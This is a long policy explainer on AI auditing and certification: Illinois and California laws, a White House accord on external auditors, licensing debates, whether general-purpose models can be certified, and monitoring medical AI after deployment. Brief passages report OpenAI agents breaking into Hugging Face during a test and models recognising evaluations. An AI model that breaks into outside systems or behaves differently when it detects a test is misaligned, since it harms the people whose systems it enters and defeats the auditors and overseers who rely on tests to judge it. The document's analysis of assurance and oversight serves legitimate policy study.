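From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with these duties. A company that crosses the size threshold later has 90 days before the audit duty begins. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these conditions for the auditor:

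- The audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.
- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither party may have a financial interest in the other.
- Neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

The report must name everyone involved in the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the methods and include the lead auditor's signature. The developer has to give the auditor the unredacted versions of its published documents, but it may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

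The competence rule applies to the audit firm, not the person who signs. An accounting firm that has hired a few safety researchers could appoint a lead auditor who has never tested a model. The reference to generally accepted standards doesn't help much either, because nobody has agreed on standards for the safety of frontier models as they have for financial audits. The Act also leaves "financial interest" undefined, so it is unclear how far the Act restricts a firm from auditing controls it helped design.

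The signatory has little to fear from the penalties. Levi and colleagues report that developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company subject to the audit requirement, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of revenue. Levi and colleagues mention no fine for an auditor who signs a careless report, so the main deterrents are probably lawsuits and damage to the audit firm's reputation.

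Even the term "third party" is open to dispute. Groves and colleagues call an assessor a second party if it has a contract with the company, and a third party if it does not. By this definition, every audit under the Illinois law will be a second-party audit, because the developer must choose and pay the auditor.

California has started with the organisations that assess AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, according to the trade outlet CIO Dive. The first, SB 813, creates "independent verification organisations", outside bodies that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on how it will select and regulate them. The agency must also convene working groups on standards and report their findings to the legislature. Each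 designated organisation will have to report annually, starting no sooner than a year after its designation.

The second bill, AB 1405, requires the same agency to open an online registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters. GovBuddy's *SB 813*, which reproduces that bill's text as of August, defines an auditor broadly enough to include a single person, a university or a corporation.

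California's "covered AI audit" covers a company's controls and legal compliance, not how often its model is wrong. A registered auditor could find everything in order at the chest-scan company without giving an opinion on the 0.65%. A buyer who took the auditor's registration as approval of the model would make the same mistake as one who relied on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

California's legislators considered stronger versions of SB 813. In an early one, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models. If the developer of a certified model was sued for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. A later version, which the California State Assembly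 analysed, would have created a commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and stricter ones for safety. The final law has neither the presumption nor the commission. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary, so companies will mainly use it if their customers or insurers ask them to.

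McNerney's office also promises rules to keep the verification organisations independent of the companies they assess. An investigation by METR shows how difficult that may be. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, METR studied their behaviour using an AI model. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A strict ban on such gifts would make assessors more independent, but it would exclude most assessors who can't spend $400,000 on one investigation. A public fund or a levy on developers could pay for the credits instead.

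Virginia has been more cautious. Its HB 797 only orders a study of licensing. A useful study would start by identifying which faults in existing AI audits a licence would have prevented.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *AISN #83* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

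1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from everyone involved.

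Large banks have a similar structure, with business units, risk managers, auditors and a board. But banks also have government examiners, whereas the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms similarly.

The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an external auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a team that tests its models for six months, while the other hires the firm that designed its controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality reviews. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain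 from such rules, but the gap in the accord is real. Desai also concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

In early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards for them to check. Stan also notes that they have no deadline to finish.

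The auditor's job may also have changed. In September, it was to assess whether the controls work. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The wording may be loose, but an auditor who monitors the models every day becomes one of the controls, and someone else has to check whether that control works.

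The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, but managers may already have chosen the auditor by then. At listed American companies, a board committee must hire the financial auditor, so that managers don't choose who examines their accounts. The signatories could adopt the same rule.

| | Must a developer hire an outside assessor? | Who may do the work? | Main date |
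|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, annually, if it is a large frontier developer | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | Organisations that the state designates | 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Auditors can join a state registry | 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | No | Under study | No licence yet |
| White House accord | The six signatories have promised to | Not defined | 31 December 2026 |

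### Voluntary schemes in Britain and in American health care

Britain set out to build an AI assurance profession before requiring anyone to use it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It forecast more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to wider use of AI. Independent third-party firms made up a small part of this market, and Groves and colleagues estimated that there were around 80 specialised AI assurance companies.

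The ministers planned to bring professional bodies and standards organisations together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need. A scheme to certify or register individuals could follow. They also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. But the government's website now marks the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. It is unclear whether the new government will carry out the plan, so a British hospital cannot count on a register of qualified assessors appearing soon.

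In the United States, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals, universities and technology companies, drew up a scheme to certify the organisations that test health-care models. The scheme is based on ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. A laboratory must disclose conflicts of interest with the developers whose models it tests, and protect the developers' data and trade secrets. This is closer to what the chest-scan hospital needs, because a small hospital could have a certified laboratory test a model on patients like its own without hiring a statistician.

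CHAI certifies laboratories, not models, so its certificate shows only that the tester is competent. In 2024, Republican members of Congress objected that large hospitals and technology companies might end up judging smaller competitors' products, and the Trump administration's health department later distanced itself from CHAI. The worry about competitors is reasonable even if every laboratory is honest, because a start-up may not want to show its model to a laboratory run by a hospital that sells a rival one.

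### The case against licensing now

A licensing exam has to test knowledge of accepted practice, but AI assurance has few accepted practices. Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted common standards, but they disagreed about who should write them, and several thought their own organisation was best placed. Nearly all the interviewees also favoured some kind of certification for people like themselves. Since many sell assurance and expect a credential to help them find clients, their support is weaker evidence in favour of certification than it first appears.

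A bad standard can be worse than none if a law makes everyone follow it. New York City requires employers who screen applicants with automated tools to commission an annual bias audit. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool picks 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every group and be useless to the employer. Licensing auditors would not fix this, because they would still have to calculate the same ratio. Several of the practitioners interviewed considered the law an inadequate test of risk because it ignores accuracy, though others thought it a helpful first step.

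Certificates can also create more confidence than they deserve. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need certification before anyone can sell them. If the public already overestimates the checks, an official title for assessors may worsen the misunderstanding.

State rules could also diverge. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork in which developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours in Illinois and New York but within 15 days in California. Separate licences would add to these differences, and an assessor might be qualified in Illinois but not in California. American accountants have largely solved this problem. Each state licenses its own accountants, but all states use the same exam, and an accountant licensed in one state can usually serve clients in another. States could do the same for AI assessors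 if they agreed on an exam early enough. The Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, so a common federal scheme looks unlikely for now.

Licensing tends to protect those who already have the licence. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that members of an occupation usually end up controlling its licensing board and use it to keep competitors out. Much of the later evidence supports him. A White House review in 2015 found that stricter licensing usually raised prices but improved quality in only two of the twelve studies it examined. But many of these studies concerned services that customers can judge fairly well for themselves. A hospital can't easily tell a good certificate from a bad one, so licensing may do more good in model assurance than it does for florists.

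Large firms could bear the costs of licensing more easily than small ones. Suppose that insurance, exams and outside quality reviews cost every licensed firm $300,000 a year. A specialist firm that signs three certificates a year would have to add $100,000 to the price of each, while a large accounting firm that signs 300 would have to add only $1,000. When Britain's competition authority studied the company audit market in 2018, four firms audited 97% of the 350 largest listed companies. If AI assurance became that concentrated, the specialists who know most about testing models could end up as subcontractors to large firms whose main expertise is in licensing.

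It seems too early to forbid unlicensed people to assess models, because nobody can yet write a good exam for the whole field. The case for a public register is much stronger. Registration costs little, and a register could list each assessor's qualifications, dismissals and past certificates without restricting who may work. Licensing could start with narrow tasks that have settled methods, such as certifying the miss rate of a model that reads scans.

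The hospital doesn't have to wait for a law. It can refuse to buy the model unless the company accepts conditions like those for an appointed actuary, and the certificate could then include:

- **Signatory:** the lead certifier, by name, who answers for the whole certificate. A named statistician and a named radiologist answer for their own parts.
- **Independence:** the company paid a fixed fee before the test began. The certifier's firm owns no shares in the company and has sold it no other services in the past three years.
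- **Previous certifiers:** one in the past two years. The company replaced that certifier after a disagreement about duplicate scans, and both accounts are attached.
- **Liability:** the certifier's firm accepts liability to the hospitals for negligent work, up to $5 million, and has insurance for that amount.
- **Track record:** 50 earlier limits at 95% confidence, two of which later data contradicted.

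## Whether general-purpose models can be certified at all

Even qualified, independent certifiers need a defined task to test. The chest-scan model has one, because it only decides whether a scan is urgent. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a popular chatbot, will answer questions about drug doses, divorce law or a broken dishwasher, and its developer can't list in advance what people will ask. Policymakers want outsiders to assess both kinds of model. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), recent proposals cover systems ranging from simple ones with well-defined uses to complex ones with many possible uses and harms.

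### The sceptics' argument

The case against certifying general-purpose models has four steps:

1. A certificate limits how often a model fails on a defined set of cases.
2. A general-purpose model accepts any question, so nobody can define that set.
3. No finite test is therefore a fair sample of what the model will face.
4. A model can pass the test and still be dangerous in use.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) concludes that approval based on benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, "will falsely certify unsafe systems". In a crash test, by contrast, a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because engineers understand the forces involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so success on one question guarantees little about the next. Instead of benchmarks, the paper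 proposes requiring human oversight and audits of real outputs for high-risk uses, and clear warnings for other uses.

Statistical certificates need a defined set of cases. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) ties each of its error limits to one fixed mix of prompts, one set of standing instructions and one choice of settings. The mix can include long conversations and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, so a certifier can cover hostile questions given a representative sample of them.

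*Controllable AI* (2026) argues that some mathematical guarantees, such as those about what a user can and cannot make a model do, hold for any mix of prompts. Such a guarantee might show that nobody can get the model to recommend 500 mg of a drug, but not that 50 mg is right for a particular patient. According to the paper, the guarantees still have to be extended from single features or layers to a whole system.

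*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, points out that the designers of a narrow system decide what counts as correct when they define its task. A general-purpose model writes arguments and judgements for which nobody has defined a correct answer. The paper concludes that a field that can't establish whether outputs are fit for use can't certify that they are safe. This argument is convincing for a summary of a witness's evidence, but much less so for drug doses, where pharmacists can usually agree on the answer.

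No finite test can fairly sample all the future uses of a general-purpose model, because nobody can draw at random from questions that people haven't asked yet, for uses that nobody has thought of. An unlimited number of possible questions doesn't by itself prevent fair sampling. Possible chest scans are unlimited too, and 3,000 random ones still supported a limit of 0.65%.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stay safe forever. The proof doesn't rule out a certificate that has an expiry date and permits some failures. In the paper's idealised setting, a simulation can check any fixed period.

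### How far answers move when someone rewords the question

A benchmark usually asks each question in one wording, while users choose their own. Stanovsky and colleagues gave 11 open models 160 harmful requests, repeating each request with 20 versions of the surrounding instructions. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20. Typically, about a quarter of the pairs of versions had significantly different scores, compared with about one in twenty expected by chance, so the effect looks real. But the experiment compared tests only with each other, so it can't show how well any of them predicts behaviour in use.

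Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, found much larger swings when they reworded benchmark questions in ways meant to leave the answer unchanged. The model Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems as originally written, but solved only 38.2% of them in every wording.

The 38.2% score is very strict, because a single failure among a dozen or more wordings counts against the problem. If failures were independent, a failure rate of 4% to 7% per wording would be enough to produce it. Results were worse for weaker models and on harder questions. Across all eight models and three benchmarks, the models lost 12% of their correct answers even when the change was just added blank space.

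Some of the rewordings may also have been faulty. The kind that lost the most correct answers, 49%, broke a problem into smaller questions. In the paper's example, the original states that one book is 5 mm thinner than another, and the reworded version asks how much thinner it is. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. The paper prints only part of the reworded problem, but if the rest also leaves out the measurements, Phi-4 was right. Thakur and colleagues used language models to check the rewordings and acknowledge that no human checked them.

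Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) included two commercial models in *Brittlebench* and had people check the riskiest changes. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
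| Added personas or emotional phrases | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Extra characters before or after | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Both companies have since released stronger models, which may cope better.

Crude scoring explains part of the sensitivity to prompt wording in earlier studies. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2 a set of science questions with 12 versions of the instructions. With a rigid scoring method, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions. When another language model marked the answers, accuracy stayed close to 90% for all of them. But average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. When people marked a sample of answers from several benchmarks, 27% of the questions had a right answer under some versions and a wrong one under others.

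Other studies found the same pattern. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 questions, each paraphrased five times. On average, the models gave different answers to different wordings of 15% to 30% of the questions. Scores fell, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrasing changed 8% to 23% of the answers from four systems that read pathology slides, but had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

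A certified error rate can remain valid despite this kind of instability if the certifier tests the model on questions in users' own words, including typing errors. Even then, the model could recommend different doses to two nurses who ask about the same patient.

The way a medical question is framed can also change a model's answer. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) showed this by giving eight models 6,614 pairs of questions, one framed positively and one negatively, with the same trial evidence for both. Medical training does not reliably prevent such shifts. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) found that it made some models more stable under rewording and others less stable.

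### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

A model can also score well on a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. A pharmacy exam, for example, gives all the facts needed for each answer, so it doesn't test whether a model asks for missing information. In practice, a nurse may forget to mention that the patient's kidneys are failing, and the model should ask.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most seriously for a certifier, only 17% drew any of their questions at random from a defined range. Without random sampling, a certifier has little basis for applying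 a benchmark's error rate to other questions. The review stops at 2024, and newer benchmarks may be better.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act incorporates benchmarks in several key provisions, and argues that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models.

Recent models also show signs of recognising evaluations. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more such signs in that model, and Anthropic lists the problem among the limitations of its own risk report. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, test cases and real cases are no longer exchangeable, and adding test questions doesn't fix that. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of real conversations but never in one that looks like a test. It would pass with 3,000 test questions or 3 million,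 and as the test grew, the calculated upper limit on its failure rate would fall further below the true rate.

### Four replies, tried on drug doses

Suppose the hospital wants an assistant, built on a general-purpose model, to answer nurses' questions about drug doses, about 500 a day. Defenders of certification have four replies to the sceptics, and each helps here to some extent.

The most common approach is to certify the assistant, not the underlying model. The certificate would name the model version, its standing instructions and the drug handbook it consults, and would limit the context of use to 200 listed drugs on adult wards. This gives the certifier a specific system to test. The certificate wouldn't cover use on the children's ward, or a nurse asking the same model the same question on a phone. The developer also couldn't advertise the model itself as certified.

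The hospital could also restrict the inputs. Nurses would choose the drug from a menu and enter the patient's weight and kidney function, and an ordinary program would do the arithmetic. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) tests a similar division of labour on design problems, including drug formulation. An impossible design received a certificate in one case out of 25 when the language model could supply the critical number itself, and in none when a fixed program calculated it. But with this safeguard, the system often gave no verdict. It certified 44 of 50 feasible designs with Gemini and 33 with Llama 3.3 70B.

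A form makes wording almost irrelevant, but it can't detect every wrong entry. If a nurse enters a 70-kilogram patient's weight in pounds, the program will calculate 2.2 times the right dose. Some questions won't fit the form, such as whether to give another tablet when a patient vomits ten minutes after taking the first, and nurses may ask an uncertified chatbot those instead.

If the hospital lets nurses type freely, the certifier also has to test what happens outside the permitted range. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes such a restricted system. Brand names and abbreviations changed its accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, while typing errors in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points. The researchers also tried 36 requests outside the intended use, such as requests for clinical advice.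 Even a perfect result would support only the claim that the failure rate on such requests is below 8%.

Sampling from real traffic deals with several of the sceptics' objections. The assistant would run silently for some weeks while nurses got their answers from pharmacists as before. Two pharmacists would then mark its answers to 3,000 questions drawn at random. The sample would contain the nurses' own wording and mistakes, and nothing in a question would reveal that it was part of a test. If the pharmacists found six wrong answers, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be 0.39%, or about two wrong answers a day.

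*Lumos* (2025), by contrast, can generate test questions by formula from a medical database. One of its templates produces questions about which of four drugs treats one disease and is unsafe for patients with another. The set of cases is exactly defined, so a limit calculated from it is valid, but few nurses ask questions in that form.

The sample still covers rare drugs poorly. A drug that comes up in one question in 1,000 will appear about three times. If the model answers all three questions correctly, the upper limit on its error rate for that drug is still 63%, and a mistake with that drug may be fatal.

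The last reply is to make the assistant abstain from doubtful questions and pass them to a pharmacist. A model's confidence is only a partial guide to which questions are doubtful. In the experiments of Thakur and colleagues, rewording still overturned 18.5% of the correct answers in which the models had been most confident. The assistant could instead ask the model each question in several wordings and abstain if the answers differ. Five rewordings exposed 74% of the unstable problems in that study, and ten exposed 93%.

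This check would miss an error that the model repeats in every wording. Lunardi and colleagues found that among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, although larger models showed the opposite pattern. The hospital would also need a pharmacist on duty at night.

With all four measures in place, certifying the assistant looks feasible, except for the rare drugs, which the hospital could take off the list. But the measures work by removing nearly everything that made the model general-purpose. The sceptics' argument still holds against certifying the underlying model.

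### Is a measuring instrument missing?

Gadi Perl, who co-wrote *Beyond Benchmarks*, proposes a remedy with Natan Levy in *Bounding the Black Box*. The paper argues that governments have written rules for risky AI without a way to check compliance. The major frameworks require safety but don't state an acceptable failure rate or a technical method for verifying one. Under the proposal, an authority first sets the permitted failure rate and the range of inputs. The developer then uses a statistical method called RoMA to check that the model stays within that rate.

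The first stage is sound and would help the nurses. A health regulator could rule that, for typed questions about the listed drugs, at most one answer in 1,000 may be wrong by more than 10% of the correct dose. The developer would know before the test that the model must answer 2,995 questions without such an error, and couldn't choose a more convenient limit afterwards.

The second stage is poorly suited to language models because RoMA uses the model's confidence in each possible wrong answer, and a model that writes free text has no fixed list of answers. Typing errors also often void the method's formal guarantee. When they do, the paper suggests switching to a different range of inputs, such as words of similar meaning, and flagging what the certificate leaves out. The nurses' certificate would then exclude typing errors, which they make every day. Romanou and colleagues found that such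 errors harmed both commercial models more than paraphrasing did.

The paper also acknowledges that random sampling can miss a narrow weakness and so certify an unsafe system, which is the failure the paper is meant to prevent. It leaves the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem. Its citation of Stanovsky and colleagues as proof that "leading" language models are unstable is less careful, because they tested open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

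Statisticians have had the exact binomial limit since 1934, so the claim that the instrument is missing also seems overstated. The limit requires neither a normal distribution nor access to the model's confidence values. For the nurses' assistant, having two pharmacists check its answers to a random sample of questions would work better than RoMA. Regulators lack an agreed failure rate and, for general-purpose models, a population of questions to sample.

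### What would settle the dispute

Most of these studies compare one test with another, but the dispute is about whether tests predict what happens in use. Certifiers could check this by using only pre-release tests to set 100 upper limits on error rates, each at 95% confidence, for assistants built on general-purpose models. Experts who don't know the limits would then mark the assistants' answers to large random samples of users' questions. If the method works, no more than about five limits should prove wrong, and eleven or more would do so by chance only about 1% of the time. Thirty wrong limits would show that the sceptics are right even about narrow uses.

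A good result would justify certifying assistants, but to certify the underlying model, tests on some uses would have to predict the error rate in others. If a register listed everything that companies had built on the model, a certifier could test 29 uses drawn from it at random. If the model stayed within the permitted error rate in all 29, the certifier could state with 95% confidence that it does so in at least 90% of the registered uses.

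Sceptics would object that next year's uses aren't on the register. Measuring how the model does in uses that companies add after the certifier has signed would settle this. If the 90% held there too, for several models in a row, it would be hard to argue that no finite test can represent what a general-purpose model will face. If it fell to 60%, a company with a new use would learn little from the certificate and have to run its own test.

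## Whether a certificate stays true after deployment

A narrow model's certificate also has to hold for future cases. The 0.65% limit on missed scans comes from existing scans, but the hospital will apply it to new ones.

Some think a certifier should approve the model once and rely on monitoring after that. A stricter view is that the certificate should lapse at every relevant change, as DO-330 requires for software tools in aviation. Others think that no document signed on a single date can justify trust in a system that keeps changing. DNV's *AssuranceOps* proposes an assurance case that engineers revisit whenever someone changes the system, finds a problem or obtains new evidence. DNV sells assurance and would gain from continuous work, but the argument still deserves an answer. The choice between these views depends largely on how quickly monitoring would reveal that a certificate was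 no longer true.

### How a true certificate becomes false

The cases can change while the model stays the same. Suppose the hospital opens a second intensive care unit, and portable machines take 30% of its urgent scans instead of 5%. Because the model does worse on portable scans, its overall miss rate could rise from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

Google's mammography system encountered such a change. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set its threshold on British data from 2016 and ran it silently at 12 London sites in 2023. At the two screening services, it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers reset the threshold after about two weeks. The system still ranked women by risk as well as before, so the threshold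 was wrong rather than the model. They noticed the problem quickly because recalls are common. A rise in missed cancers would have taken much longer to detect, because screening found only 73 cancers among 9,266 women.

The model or the software around it can also change, and an update that is better on average can still be worse for some patients. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of a commercial mammography model on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers found at screening, up from 642, but 11 cancers that had the top score under the older version lost it. Among 200 cancers that doctors found between screenings, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it.

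Some changes are outside the AI company's control. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* simulated a scanner manufacturer's update that sharpens the images, and the update suddenly shifted the model's balance between missed cases and false alarms. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) found that image-processing versions and settings differed across 498 British machines and changed over time, but did not measure the effect on any AI model.

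Finally, people can start using the model differently. If the hospital let the model report "not urgent" scans without a radiologist, a tool for ordering the queue would become a tool for diagnosis. The hospital would also stop finding out about urgent scans the model had missed. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample.

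### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

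The study also measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without. Random scores would give 0.5. The researchers found 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Much of this gap came from what each side counted. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the public health authorities' and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Hospitals wanted to know which patients had sepsis that nobody had noticed, and Epic's figure had never measured how well the model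 identified them. The case is therefore weak evidence that models deteriorate.

Later results were mixed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* put the original model's AUC at 0.65 across several hospital systems, but it varied widely between them. In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it in 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the old version at every site.

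The alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A Michigan hospital that copied Emory's threshold would miss more than the 40% of cases it expected to miss. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

The alerts can also distort the test. A doctor who sees one may order antibiotics and a blood culture, which the researchers count as signs of a suspected infection, so the model looks more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes this distortion less likely in their study.

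In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model, four years after the Michigan study reported bad results for it.

### How many cases a new site must label

A hospital that can't rely on the developer's figure has to test the model on its own cases, and someone has to label those cases with the correct answers. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, measured how many labels a site needs. They tested five open models that can read images on three sets of medical image questions. For each set, they looked for a cut-off in the model's confidence above which, with 95% statistical confidence, no more than 20% of the answers would be wrong.

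A set of 250 or fewer labelled questions was not enough to certify any cut-off for the five models together. The table shows the best results with more labels, which came from using half the labels to improve the confidence score and the other half to certify the cut-off.

| Questions about | Labelled questions | Answers above the certified cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, CT and MRI scans | 1,000 | 37.6% |
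| Images from many specialties | 2,500 | 9.3% |
| Pathology slides | 2,500 | 11.4% |

With a stricter limit of 10% wrong answers, they found no certificate for the five models together in 77 attempts. With a 5% limit, they found none in 462 attempts, even for single models. This is partly because they split the permitted 5% chance of error among 100 cut-offs, so certifying a 5% limit would require at least 149 accepted answers without a mistake. The models answered between 31% and 72% of the questions correctly, so such a run would be rare.

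When a cut-off was chosen without a safety margin, to give just under 20% errors on a site's labelled questions, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. With certified cut-offs, this happened in 1 of 210 cases.

A more accurate model needs fewer labels. The chest-scan hospital's silent trial supported a limit of 2% after fifteen days, but the hospital would need ten months to repeat the company's test on 3,000 urgent scans. The study used benchmark questions rather than a hospital's own, and another language model marked the answers, so its numbers are only a rough guide for a real site. The study's guarantee ends when the scanner, case mix or question style changes, and the site must then label and certify again. If each round takes ten months, a certificate that lapsed at every change would seldom be valid.

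### Noticing that the miss rate has doubled

Suppose the chest-scan model's miss rate suddenly rises from 0.4% to 0.8%. The hospital sees about 300 urgent scans a month, so the average rises from 1.2 misses a month to 2.4. One month's count is weak evidence of the change, because three or more misses occur in 12% of months at the old rate and in 43% at the new one.

The hospital could instead count misses over 2,300 urgent scans and raise an alarm at 15 or more. If nothing has changed, this gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. If the rate has doubled, it catches the change about 82% of the time. How long this takes depends on how many scans radiologists check:

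| Scans checked | Urgent scans among them each month | Time to reach 2,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 300 | 7½ months |
| A random tenth | 30 | More than 6 years |
| Every scan at ten such hospitals | 3,000 | 23 days |

To notice within one month, this hospital would have to check 46,000 scans, and it makes only 6,000.

A running total, which statisticians call a CUSUM chart, usually gives an earlier warning because it doesn't require a fixed number of scans. The total starts at zero and never goes below it. Each miss adds 1, and each urgent scan subtracts 1/173, so the total drifts down at the old miss rate and up at the new one. The hospital raises the alarm when the total passes a chosen level.

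| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a doubling | Extra misses before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 years | 3 months | 4 |
| 4 | 3.6 years | 4½ months | 5 |
| 5 | 8 years | 6 months | 7 |

*KAISEN* (2026) reports the same trade-off in monitoring whether clinical risk models stay fair across patient groups. Doubling the alarm threshold cut false alarms to a fifth, but about 3,400 patients received scores from a degraded model before an alarm, up from 1,800. The paper recommends no standard threshold, because the choice depends on how much harm a delayed alarm does and how much work a false alarm creates.

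The chest-scan figures assume that:

- the doubling is sudden and permanent;
- misses are independent of each other;
- radiologists read every scan and find every urgent case the model missed;
- the model really missed 0.4% of urgent scans at this hospital before the change.

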